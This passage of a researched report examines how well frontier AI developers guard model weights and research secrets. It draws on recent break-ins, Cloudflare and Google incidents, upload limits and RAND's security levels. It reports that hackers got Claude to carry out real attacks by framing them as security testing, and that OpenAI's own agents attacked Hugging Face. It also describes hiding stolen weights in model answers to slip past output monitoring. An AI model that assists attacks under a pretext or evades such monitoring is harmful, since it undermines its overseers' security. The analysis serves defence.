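Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of systems for sales, personnel and IT, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic account records. It said that the researchers had not reached customers' messages, the models' replies, source code or weights, according to Inc. Russia's account of the *Post*'s story. Anthropic's list of what they had not reached does not mention research discussions. Cathedral says it got into Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models, The Indian Express reported, and a state could learn a good deal from such channels without seeing any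 code.

The personnel records could also help a state recruit an insider. Salaries, job offers and meeting transcripts would help it work out who handles the most valuable research and who might be unhappy with their pay.

Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the researchers reported it, and that it shut off their access "the same day". If that means the day of the alert, the response was much faster than the 14-day median in Mandiant's investigations. A response that fast could well interrupt someone trying to copy terabytes of weights. But the agents had reached salaries and transcripts by then, so a thief who wanted only those might have finished. Anthropic also disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed repairs, and it found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

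The two companies still disagree about how serious the break-in was. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Cathedral could have accessed little data and still left things out of its report. If it did leave things out, Anthropic has to establish what Cathedral reached from its own logs rather than from Cathedral's account.

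Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the *Post*'s request. He thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have handled its outside software much better, but said that connecting such software safely is a problem for every company. His opinion deserves more weight than either company's because he was not defending his own work.

### The testers' interests and OpenAI's response

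Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to companies and the American government. It has raised $160 million from investors, who value it at $1.4 billion, and recently won contracts with three federal agencies. Its report circulated among government departments, and an unnamed senior official told the *Post* that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China was probably not far behind. Cathedral benefits when officials draw that conclusion. Hacktron also gains customers from a famous break-in, and it invites readers to book a demonstration in its post about OpenAI.

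The developers have the opposite interest, because OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public, and investors will not want to hear that strangers can read internal messages. The safest facts to rely on are therefore those both sides accept. OpenAI and Hacktron agree that outsiders used an employee's account to get into private code. Anthropic and Cathedral agree that outsiders reached internal business systems through a supplier's software.

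After Hacktron's break-in and an attack by OpenAI's own AI agents on the company Hugging Face, OpenAI production engineers reassigned to security work "found a number of serious issues" and fixed them, according to its president, Greg Brockman. This is an admission against the company's interest, and it means the flaws Hacktron used were probably not the only serious ones at the time.

On 2 November, a week after the *Post*'s story, OpenAI announced that it was preparing another internal "security sprint", with Cathedral as a partner. Cathedral's researchers and OpenAI's staff are to use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. The announcement came after Reuters asked OpenAI about its employees' security concerns. OpenAI wrote that "traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient", a line TechRadar quoted in its headline.

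OpenAI also raised its bounties. It had paid Hacktron $6,500, stressing that the payment was for the flaw in its own login system, because its rules excluded tests of the forum. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* relays OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. In that example, the reward rises from $6,500 to $51,577, including bonuses. An exceptional finding can now earn up to $172,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

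Larger rewards should persuade more honest researchers to spend weeks looking for flaws in OpenAI's systems, but a government would probably pay more to anyone willing to sell to it. The new maximum is about a third of the $500,000 that RAND used as an illustrative price for a single browser flaw.

### What a penetration test proves

Three people with a few thousand dollars' worth of AI reached OpenAI's private code, so a capable intelligence service could very probably have done the same that week. It can employ people with the same skills, ignore a bounty programme's rules, and combine hacking with methods that researchers aren't allowed to use, such as bribing an employee.

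One reason for caution in applying these results to spies is that researchers who plan to report their work don't need to hide it, while a spy who sets off an alarm may lose both the access and the method. But Hacktron got from the forum server to OpenAI's code in about half a day, so a spy using the same route would not have had to stay hidden for long.

A successful break-in by researchers shows only the minimum that attackers could have done at the time, because the researchers may have stopped early or missed an easier route. It also reflects the company's security before the repairs. Darin Fredde of the security firm Ridge Security told TechRadar that a company should have someone independent verify that a route is closed, rather than assume that a successful patch has closed it.

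Neither break-in shows that outsiders could have reached model weights. Infobae argues that each AI developer is effectively two companies, one that closely guards its models and another that handles payroll and chat with ordinary business software. This fits what is known of both break-ins, in which outsiders got in through the second. But the break-ins do not establish Infobae's conclusion that the protections around the models held. Hacktron deliberately stopped once it had its proof, so it did not test the controls around OpenAI's weights.

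Cathedral's failed attempts to break into Anthropic's own software are better evidence that a developer's defences can work. Failed tests rarely become public, and Anthropic, which reported this one, had an interest in doing so. But the attempts were a few days' work by a start-up, far less than the hundred people working for a year that RAND assumes for a standard operation by a leading cyber power.

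Companies keep most test results private, whether the testers got in or not. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI hired the security firm SpecterOps in 2025 to attack its corporate, cloud and production systems continuously, but the announcement doesn't show whether the attacks succeeded. The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* noted that OpenAI was not publishing the flaws people submitted to its bounty programme. These two break-ins therefore can't be used to calculate a success rate, and neither can the five published state breaches.

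### AI agents as a cheaper means of attack

Hacktron's researchers first asked a version of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had made available to vetted security specialists, to turn the image flaw into a working attack, but it failed. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, and by the next day the new model had succeeded. The release made the attack practical for the team even though the forum's defences had not changed.

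Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security told the *Journal* that finding flaws used to depend on a few thousand experts. AI agents now give less skilled people some of that ability. Vetting users of specialised models may slow this, but the security firm ThreatDown found people selling illicit access to such accounts for as little as $800.

OpenAI says that in October 2026 it ran an unreleased security model on Linux, the operating system that most servers use, and produced 948 working attacks for about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 each, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026). Each attack lets someone with a limited account on a machine take full control of it. At that price, the $10,000 budget that RAND assigns to a lone professional hacker would buy seven attacks.

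A real attacker could not yet buy these flaws so cheaply, because the model was not on sale. OpenAI's agents also worked in isolated test environments, whereas someone attacking a real company must first get an account on the right machine, then avoid alarms and find the valuable data. Such a flaw makes one of those steps easier. Even so, OpenAI concluded that a well-resourced attacker with a limited account on an unpatched machine should be treated as already having full control of it.

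In November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers, probably working for the Chinese government, had used Claude in real attacks on roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Claude did 80% to 90% of the operational work while people directed the strategy. The attackers got Claude to take part by presenting the attacks as legitimate security testing. Only a "small number" of the attacks succeeded, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*.

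This is one of the few cases with public figures for both attempts and successes, though the number of successes is vague. Anthropic could count the failures because the hackers ran their attacks through its own service. If a state ran a model on its own computers, no AI company could do so. The low success rate is also a year old, and the models have improved a lot since.

Cheap attacks probably help small groups more than states, which already had zero-days and people who could find more. A start-up with a strong model can now do some of what once took a government team, so its results indicate a state's hacking ability better than they would have a few years ago. States still have their advantages outside hacking, such as recruited insiders.

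Defenders can use the same tools, and a developer can search its own code with models that outsiders don't have yet. OpenAI's Linux project produced patches as well as attacks. But defenders have to fix flaws quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reported that Anthropic is cutting the time it gives software makers to fix serious flaws from 90 days to 30, because it thinks that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. On the day Anthropic announced the change, Google reported finding a server with an attacker's own system for discovering flaws and building attacks that exploit them.

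Both break-ins in 2026 used flaws in outside software. An AI developer can fix its own code within hours, as OpenAI did in July, but it has to wait for its suppliers to fix theirs. If it finds a flaw in a supplier's product first, it can only disconnect the product or watch it closely until a fix arrives.

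## Attacks that ordinary security stopped or contained

Google, Cloudflare and OpenAI have each described attacks that their defences stopped or confined to a small part of the company. These accounts are the best evidence in favour of ordinary security done well.

### Google's logins after Aurora

When the Aurora hackers got past Google's outer defences in 2009, they met few internal ones. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, described the security of that period as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle". Remote employees joined the internal network through a VPN, an encrypted connection that gives a distant laptop the same network access as one in the building.

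In 2010 Google began replacing this arrangement with a system called BeyondCorp, as Saltonstall explained in *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* (2017). BeyondCorp gives an employee access to one service at a time instead of the whole network, depending on who she is and which machine she is using, so an intruder who takes over her account can't move freely between services. The change took years, and in the process Google discovered services it thought had been shut down long ago. Removing such leftovers is useful in itself, since Russian intelligence officers got into Microsoft's email in 2023 through an old test account.

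In 2017, Google also began requiring employees to log in with a hardware key, a small device that they plug in and press. Until then, they had typed a password and a one-time code from a phone app. The basic model of the key cost $20. In July 2018, Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, that nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees on a work account since the change.

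The spokesperson claimed only that Google had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers", which would not include a takeover that nobody noticed. Still, well over a year without a known takeover is a strong result, because Google is an obvious target and some of 85,000 people will always fall for a convincing message.

Hardware keys are little help when a real employee logs in and is tricked into approving the theft. In June 2025 criminals got into a Google database run on Salesforce, an outside company's sales software. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025), these criminals usually phone an employee, pose as IT support, and talk the employee into approving a malicious program that exports the data. Google said it cut off their access after they had taken only basic business information, such as names and contact details, most of it already public.

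### The phishing campaign of 2022

On 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, received text messages within one minute. The messages linked to a copy of the company's login page, where three employees entered their passwords, according to Cloudflare (2022).

The fake page immediately sent each password to the attackers, who could enter it on the real page. At most companies, the real page would then have asked for a one-time code. The fake page asked for one too, and the attackers could have used it before it expired, because a one-time code works no matter who enters it.

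A hardware key produces a login response that works only on the site that requested it. If an employee uses her key on a fake page, the attackers get nothing they can use on the real one. She can't read the response out to a caller either, because she never sees it. The attackers tried to log in to Cloudflare with the correct passwords and failed. Cloudflare found the failed logins in its records, so there is little doubt that the keys stopped them.

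Its other defences had mixed results. Cloudflare watches for new web addresses that imitate its name, but the attackers had registered theirs less than 40 minutes before sending the messages, too recently for the system to detect. Employees began reporting the messages within about a minute, and Cloudflare had reset the three passwords within the hour. More than 90% of such reports turn out to be false alarms, but the company encourages them anyway, and it did not reprimand the three employees.

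The same month, attackers sent very similar messages to employees of Twilio, a company that sends texts and makes calls for other businesses. Some employees entered their passwords, which let the attackers into Twilio's internal tools. They reached the accounts of 209 customers and 93 users of Authy, Twilio's app for login codes, according to the company's *Incident Report* (2022). Twilio discovered the intrusion on 4 August but still saw unauthorised activity on 9 August. Afterwards it gave every employee a hardware key.

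Okta, the login company whose pages the attackers were imitating, was one of the affected customers. It used Twilio to text login codes to some of its own customers' employees. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* reports that the intruders accessed data relevant to Okta.

The two attacks are about as close to a controlled comparison as real attacks provide. The messages were alike, arrived at about the same time, and fooled employees at both companies. Cloudflare sells many of the products it credits in its account, but other companies make the keys, and Twilio's decision to buy them also supports the explanation that the keys made the difference.

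The comparison is weaker evidence about states, because the attackers were probably criminals. They targeted technology and telecoms companies and people involved in cryptocurrency, and they relied on persuading someone to type in a password. An intelligence service that failed this way could instead use a zero-day against an employee's laptop. It could also steal a login token after the employee has used her key, as Hacktron's researchers did to reach OpenAI's code.

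### A suspected state inside Cloudflare

Cloudflare faced a more capable attacker the following year. In October 2023, intruders broke into Okta and stole credentials that gave access to Cloudflare's systems. Cloudflare meant to replace all of the thousands of credentials, but missed four that it wrongly believed were unused. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas) describes day by day what the intruders did with those four.

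The four credentials belonged to programs. Programs can't press a hardware key, so companies commonly let them log in with a password or token alone. The keys that had stopped the phishing in 2022 therefore did not protect these accounts.

The intruders began trying the credentials on 14 November and were soon reading Cloudflare's wiki and its database of bug reports. They opened only 202 of about 194,000 wiki pages and 36 of some two million bug reports. They searched for terms such as "remote access" and "secret", and read about the company's response to the Okta breach. On 16 November they created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's.

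On 22 November the attackers installed a remote-control tool on a server. Over the next day they looked at 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 onto that server. Cloudflare could not determine whether they had moved the code out of the company, so it treated all 76 as stolen.

At 15:58 the next day, Thanksgiving, the intruders added one of the stolen accounts to a group of administrators, and an automatic alert reached the security team two minutes later. Staff disabled the account within 35 minutes of the alert but did not remove the remote-control tool until about 20 hours after the alert.

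The intruders had been active for nine days before the alert. That is short compared with the median of 122 days in the espionage cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, but it was long enough to find and copy the code they wanted. They were detected because they changed an administrators' group. More patient intruders might have avoided that change and kept reading undetected for longer.

The attackers could not get from the wiki and code to the systems that run Cloudflare's network. They tried and failed to get into the tools that build and release its software, and into a server controlling equipment in a São Paulo data centre that had not yet opened. Prince and colleagues credit access rules, firewalls and hardware keys, which kept each part of the company separate from the others. The security firm CrowdStrike investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

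Cloudflare's response went well beyond ordinary practice. It replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruders, and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. It returned the São Paulo equipment to the manufacturers, who found nothing wrong with it, and replaced it anyway. The work was the company's highest priority for over a month. Microsoft, by contrast, was still trying to remove Midnight Blizzard from its systems about eight weeks after detecting it.

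Cloudflare believes that the intruders worked for a state and wanted lasting, widespread access to its network, which they did not get. They may well have taken source code, though, and they chose it carefully. Nearly all of the 76 repositories dealt with subjects such as backups, logins, remote access and network management. Cloudflare could be fairly relaxed about this because it publishes much of its code and was mainly worried about passwords left inside. An AI developer that lost 76 well-chosen repositories might have lost its best training methods.

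The Cloudflare case is more encouraging for model weights because they are normally kept on production systems, the kind of system the intruders could not reach from the company's office software.

### SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI

In May 2024 an outside source warned OpenAI that SweetSpecter, a group OpenAI suspects is based in China, was sending malicious emails to some OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes emails whose sender posed as a ChatGPT user asking for help. An employee who opened the attachment, "some problems.zip", and then the file inside it would have seen a list of ChatGPT error messages while malware installed itself in the background. The malware could take screenshots, copy files and run commands.

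OpenAI's email security blocked the messages before they reached the employees' work inboxes. SweetSpecter also wrote to personal accounts, which a company's filter doesn't normally cover. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) says those attempts also failed, but explains only how the company stopped the ones sent to work addresses.

A filter that any large company might have was enough here because the attack was ordinary. The attack didn't test the defences behind the filter. At Google in 2009, the attackers combined targeted messages with a browser flaw that had no patch, but SweetSpecter's attachment didn't need such a valuable flaw. OpenAI's account is therefore good evidence that ordinary security can stop a state operation that sends similar emails to many targets, but much weaker evidence that it can stop one that spends a year on a single company.

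The warning also led OpenAI to a group of ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the attackers. OpenAI could read the users' requests, which few other companies could have done, and found that they had asked for help finding software flaws and choosing attachment names that would not be blocked. It banned the accounts.

### Why weights may be easier to guard

Login keys and email filters work the same way whatever the thief is after. Companies can also protect model weights by limiting uploads, because a thief has to move so much data. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt, argues that their size might make weights much easier to secure than emails or source code.

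Few people need to copy weights, either. Programmers have to read code to do their jobs, but most people who work with a model need only its answers. A developer can therefore keep the weights on a few machines and limit how much data leaves them without disrupting most employees' work.

If a data centre lets out 10 gigabytes a day beyond its normal traffic, a thief needs 100 days to send out one terabyte. Compressing the file tenfold cuts that to 10 days. A slower theft is more likely to be caught because the defender has another chance to notice it each day. The table assumes, for illustration, that this chance is 2% a day.

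| Daily limit | Time to send 1 terabyte | Chance nobody notices | Time if compressed tenfold | Chance nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabytes | 10 days | 82% | 1 day | 98% |
| 10 gigabytes | 100 days | 13% | 10 days | 82% |
| 1 gigabyte | 1,000 days | Almost none | 100 days | 13% |

Compression thus helps the thief as much as loosening the limit tenfold would. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) investigated how far compression could go. Developers already compress models, but their compressed versions have to run quickly. A thief can accept a version that doesn't run properly at first and repair it later with some extra training.

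The researchers report compressing a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), about 16 times with little loss. After repair training, it scored 54.9% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. When they compressed a model with 7 billion parameters about tenfold, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, on a test where guessing gets about 25%. But they gave the larger model far less repair training, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

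The study also suggests that compression of 100 times or more may be possible, because larger models appeared easier to compress. That claim has less support. The researchers measured how closely the largest model's compressed numbers matched the originals, but did not fully test how well the compressed model worked. All the models studied were far smaller than a frontier model.

Brown and colleagues estimate that compressing a model's weights could cut the time needed to steal them from months to days. In their scenario, the thief already controls a server that holds the weights, but the defender inspects all outgoing traffic and lets through only what looks like an answer from the model. The thief therefore has to hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers to accounts he controls.

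Answers to customers make it hard to limit outgoing data. By the study's figures, a service that sends 100 million people ten pages of text each per day, at about 3 kilobytes a page, sends out 3 terabytes daily, close to the 3.6 terabytes the study's model takes up. A limit on a popular service's total traffic therefore can't be anywhere near as low as 10 gigabytes a day, so the developer has to set a strict limit on everything except answers and check the answers separately. Pictures, sound and video leave even more room to hide data. Brown and colleagues suggest producing them on separate machines, so that the ones holding the language model send out only text.

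Even so, the study describes strict upload limits as among the most straightforward and effective defences. As the table shows, a developer can respond to better compression by tightening the limit, until it interferes with the service.

Anthropic has adopted the idea. In May 2025, it said that its systems could block suspicious traffic when unusual network use suggested a theft. It expected the limits eventually to become so low that removing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise "significantly compromised" its systems. The limits were therefore still looser than Anthropic wanted. Setting them had already improved its ability to detect intruders, because it had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

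### Ways around the limit

A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from walking out with the weights on a hard drive. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that stolen weights must leave a data centre either through its internet connection or physically, and Brown and colleagues assume their thief has no physical access. A technician with access to the right machine could carry out several terabytes in one evening. An insider who manages the network might also be able to raise the limit or turn off the alarm for a night.

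Developers can defend against this by searching people at the door, disabling the ports on servers and requiring two people to approve a change. But many rent computers in other companies' data centres, and so depend on those companies' guards and technicians. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how someone with access to the hardware could read weights from the memory of AI chips, or from the connections between chips and the rest of the computer, without breaking into the software that runs the model. Some chips can encrypt those connections, but the paper says most models run without that protection because it slows them down.

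The limit also has to cover every copy of the weights. If researchers keep weights on their laptops, as Thiergart said some still did in 2025, a thief can steal them from a laptop instead of the data centre.

Research secrets fit easily within the 10-gigabyte limit, which allows more than three million pages of text at 3 kilobytes a page. To protect them, a developer has to rely on the kind of separation Cloudflare had between its office software and its network, but within the research department, where people most want to share their work.

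### Attacks that nobody noticed

Each company in these cases reported only the attacks it knew about. Cloudflare could describe the 2022 phishing in detail because it had records of the failed logins, and it had an outside firm check its account of the 2023 intrusion. Google's statement about its hardware keys had no such check. OpenAI learned of SweetSpecter's campaign from someone else, although its filter had already blocked the emails.

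A company that stops one attack may be missing another from the same group. Okta often saw the group behind the 2022 phishing return to the same organisation with several fake sites within hours. A state has more ways to attack than that group did, and the company is most likely to learn about the attempts the state gives up on.

Brown and colleagues tested a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when each copy was made, which could reveal a theft afterwards. The mark took few resources to add and survived further training, but the researchers didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. It helps only if the owner can examine the stolen copy, and an intelligence service would keep that copy to itself.

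Walker recalled that the other Aurora victims either hadn't discovered the intrusion or hadn't wanted to disclose it. Any that hadn't discovered it could have honestly said that their security was working.

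## Expert assessments and the developers' own security claims

Security specialists can judge a company's defences before an attack by listing the ways an attacker could get in and estimating which attackers could use each one. RAND did this for model weights in 2024, and other specialists and some developers now use its five security levels to describe how well a developer is protected.

### How RAND made its estimates

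RAND interviewed 32 people. Six were government specialists in information security, six were prominent figures in the security industry, and two were experts on insider threats. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and another four had previously worked at such companies. More than half therefore knew developers' systems from the inside. Their own interests could have biased their answers in different directions, since a head of security may want to protect the company's reputation or get a bigger budget.

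RAND used the interviews and published sources to compile a list of 38 methods that could help a thief reach and copy weights. They include exploiting old software, stealing passwords, bribing staff, reading the faint radio signals that computers give off, and sending in soldiers. For each method, RAND looked for a real attack that had used it. Where it found none, it kept the method only if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several testified that it had happened in secret. Readers can't check that testimony, but RAND relied on it for only a few advanced methods.

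The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each of the five categories of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND showed them its tentative scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue with one another. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. RAND calls the final scores a "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND overruled an expert only when known attacks contradicted the expert's view.

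RAND also used the scores to set the security levels. If an attack method scored above 1 for a category of attacker, RAND included defences against that method in the level for that category.

Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for amateurs, lone professionals and crime syndicates but higher for at least one of the two categories of state operation, so only a company worried about states needs to defend against them. The difference between states and other attackers is less clear for the other thirty, some of which are cheap. RAND mentions a USB cable, on sale for $180, that gives whoever plants it full remote control of a device.

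These scores are easy to overinterpret because they describe a single attempt against an average technology company at SL1, whose security is weaker than that of the leading developers now. A method also counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if most of the work of stealing them remains.

RAND scored attack methods separately and did not estimate the probability of a complete theft, which also depends on how many methods the thief can try at each step. In a hypothetical theft with three steps, a thief with one method per step, each 60% likely to work, succeeds with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. If he has two independent methods per step, each still 60% likely to work, his chance at each step rises to 1 − 0.4², or 84%, and his chance of completing the theft rises to 0.84³, or about 59%.

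The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about states and about spying methods outside computer networks. Two of the widest disagreements were over how feasible it is to read leaked signals and whether some attackers have large numbers of zero-days. The estimates are therefore least certain for nation-state attackers, about whom there is also the least public evidence.

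RAND thinks its scores may be too low. Many of the national-security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is plausible, since the NSA's taps on Google's and Yahoo's links became public only through a leak. But outsiders can't check the claim, and people who spend their careers around successful spying may overestimate how often it works.

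The experts agreed that insiders were a serious danger, and the cases at Google and OpenAI have since supported that view. RAND also notes that heavy spending on security did not prevent severe breaches at several American intelligence agencies, which helps explain why RAND promises so little even at SL5.

### What stopping a determined state would require

At SL3, a developer already has to stop its own researchers from copying the files they work with, which most technology companies don't do. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed public plan for SL5, sets out how that level would change the way the company operates. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical side has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre companies.

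The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. The main ones differ from ordinary practice as follows:

| | Ordinary technology company | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Connected to the internet, with logins and filters | No connection to any outside network |
| Code that can touch the weights | Whatever authorised engineers choose to run | Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed |
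| Copying between sites | Over the network | On encrypted drives, if the data exceeds a physical limit on the connection |
| Buildings | Badges, guards and cameras | Shielded rooms without wireless devices, entered through double-door vestibules |
| Staff | Background check on hiring | Interviews with the employee and referees, then continuing checks and monitoring |
| AI chips | Standard commercial products | Chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them |

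The weights are stored in "weight enclaves", small areas inside the isolated network that contain as little software as possible. Engineers can't program interactively in an enclave, so they have to write their code elsewhere and have it tested and signed first. AI models can run research experiments in the wider isolated network, but not in an enclave.

Each enclave has to fit inside one building. If the company wants to move out more data than the connection allows, somebody has to carry it out on a drive. This could rule out training a single model across distant data centres. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative alternative in which the sites train separately and exchange updates by drive once a day.

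Smaller transfers between sites could still use a network link protected by two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even several such devices in a row would stop a nation-state attacker.

Their requirements for the rooms come from the US government's rules for places where officials handle intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that muffles sound and blocks radio signals. Windows are forbidden unless safety rules require them. Only people with the highest internal clearance can enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. Under such rules, an engineer without clearance could hardly have planted a recorder in OpenAI's conference room alone.

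Chips are harder to secure because a developer can't build them on its own. Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer some protection, but that protection depends partly on the computer's main processor. Chip makers' commercial security guarantees also exclude physical attacks. New security features take years to design, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to persuade the manufacturer well before then.

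Incoming data is another unsolved problem. A developer has to give its models text and code from outside, and an attacker could plant material in that data that makes a model sabotage research or help the attacker steal it. The draft requires the company to hold such data in a separate area and screen it, but says no known screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

SL5 would also interfere with selling access to a model. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer whose AI is close to automating AI research, and whose models are worth more to it as researchers than as a product. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart left open whether a developer could keep answering customers' requests at all under SL5. A company that depends on subscriptions can hardly move its best-selling model to a network that customers can't reach. It could keep an unreleased model there, but to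 sell access to that model, it would have to put a copy outside that network.

### How long it would take, and whether companies can do it alone

In May 2025, Thiergart said the developers were not on track even to have the option of SL5. She thought the building work had to happen within one or two years and that the industry was "probably about three years late". Her group aimed to make SL5 possible within three years. By March 2026, the target was 2028 or 2029.

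Meeting that target would let a developer reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but would not in itself put any developer at that level. The task force chose this goal because the buildings and chips can't be ordered in an emergency, while many other measures can wait. The goal also spares companies from slowing their research before they think it necessary, but it leaves them exposed if they decide too late, because an intelligence service can attack before a developer considers its models worth protecting at SL5.

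Some specialists doubt that a company could reach SL5 alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only a government has the powers SL5 requires, including counterintelligence to detect infiltration. It also argues that a company that considers only its own profits will stop adding security too early, because each extra layer costs more than the last while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society.

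The economic argument seems sound, because the developer would bear only a small part of the damage if a stolen model helped a foreign army. The claim that companies lack the necessary powers is partly right. *AI Security Priorities* lists isolated facilities among the things companies can't set up independently, yet much of the SL5 draft describes how a company could build them. However, a company can't search classified files for an applicant's name, and it may never learn that an employee has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer unless an agency tells it.

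Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a company can vet people well enough without government help. They describe their system as the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance. But Thiergart said in her talk that US clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and that the usual division of secrets into compartments would slow research too much.

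### Where specialists place the developers

Thiergart has given the most specific public estimate. In May 2025 she said most frontier developers were at the end of SL2 and moving firmly into SL3. She thought the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, while some others were much lower. She called this her own estimate and noted that nobody publishes such figures.

She is in a good position to guess because her group works with the developers' security staff. She also has a reason to stress the distance still to go, since in the same talk she asked policymakers to reward companies for reaching SL4 and SL5, for instance with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. But her estimate of SL2 to SL3 isn't alarmist, because it implies that most developers can stop nearly everyone except states and some well-resourced criminals and insiders.

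The estimate is more than a year old, and developers have spent heavily on security since. Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 suggests the estimate overstated how well research secrets are protected. The break-in cost less, excluding the researchers' time, than the budget RAND assumes for a lone professional hacker. SL2 should stop most attacks of that kind, though one success doesn't disprove the estimate.

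Other specialists have given assessments without assigning security levels. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Vox, "If China wants to get the stuff, China will get the stuff," Nelson reports in *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Shows How Easily America's AI Secrets Could Slip Out*. He thinks many companies aren't prepared for a well-resourced state. According to Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?*, Glenn Chafetz, a former CIA officer who heads an institute that studies state-sponsored spying, tells technology companies that they are playing a game whose rules they don't know. Both men have relevant experience, but in these remarks neither describes a test of any developer's current defences.

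Paul Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, where he reportedly said, "We are not able to adequately secure AI developments." His assessment attracted more attention because of his position. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, ran safety work at the American government's AI agency, and had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety and security in September.

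The quotation comes from two press accounts. The fuller one, Hayes's *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Exposes Leaks in America's Prized AI Secrets*, carries a notice that AI tools helped to write it, so the exact words are less certain than the general point. The lectures were mostly about the danger that AI systems might seize power. In his introduction to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the host of the published version summarises Christiano's view that developers should probably slow down until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later if they must, which is consistent with the reported remark.

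Hayes's account also shows what Christiano meant by "adequate" security. He asked his audience to imagine that further progress had become dangerous and that Americans wanted to slow down. If a rival such as China already had the models or the methods, slowing down would mean falling behind it. By this standard, security is inadequate if a rival state can steal enough to make a pause too risky, even if the theft never hurts the developer's business.

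A member of OpenAI's security committee has little to gain from saying that the industry can't protect its work, so his remark deserves more weight than a rival's would. But he had been on the committee for only about two months, spoke for himself, and referred to the whole industry. Neither press account reports any evidence he gave for the remark. He also wants AI development to slow down, partly because of poor security.

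The charity that republished the lectures advocates new laws on AI. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) calls the protection of today's most powerful technological secrets "alarmingly inadequate" in its introduction to a video on China's progress. This is a campaigner's summary and adds little to the other assessments.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until September 2026, was better placed to explain why security lagged. According to Hayes, he said practical defences were underfunded before the attack on Hugging Face because research on making AI behave as intended had more prestige at OpenAI than everyday security. He also blamed the pressure to move fast and the difficulty of containing the company's own AI agents. OpenAI researchers say security has improved considerably since then. Robinson's point about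 prestige is useful because an outsider could not easily have observed it, and because it doesn't depend on predicting what a foreign state could do.

These assessments are less independent than they look, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected experts would be. The field is small, so the same people advise on one report after another and borrow each other's terms. Christiano was one of the experts RAND thanked in 2024. Three others on that list, Vijay Bolina, Jason Clinton and Phil Venables, are also listed as contributors to the SL5 draft.

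Some of the experts also have products or services to sell. Dan Lahav, one of RAND's six authors, came from the security company Pattern Labs, and contributors to the SL5 draft include executives of companies that sell security services or secure hardware. Vendors can still be right about a weakness, and people who break into systems for a living are often well placed to find one. But a buyer has reason to check whether the people recommending a measure, such as a windowless building, would profit from it.

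No one cited here has publicly placed a developer at SL5. RAND, the SL5 task force and the critics all expect a top-priority state operation to get past today's defences. The disagreement is about the standard operations of leading cyber powers, one level below. A developer at SL3 would not reliably stop those, but one that protected its weights to SL4 might.

### What the developers claim

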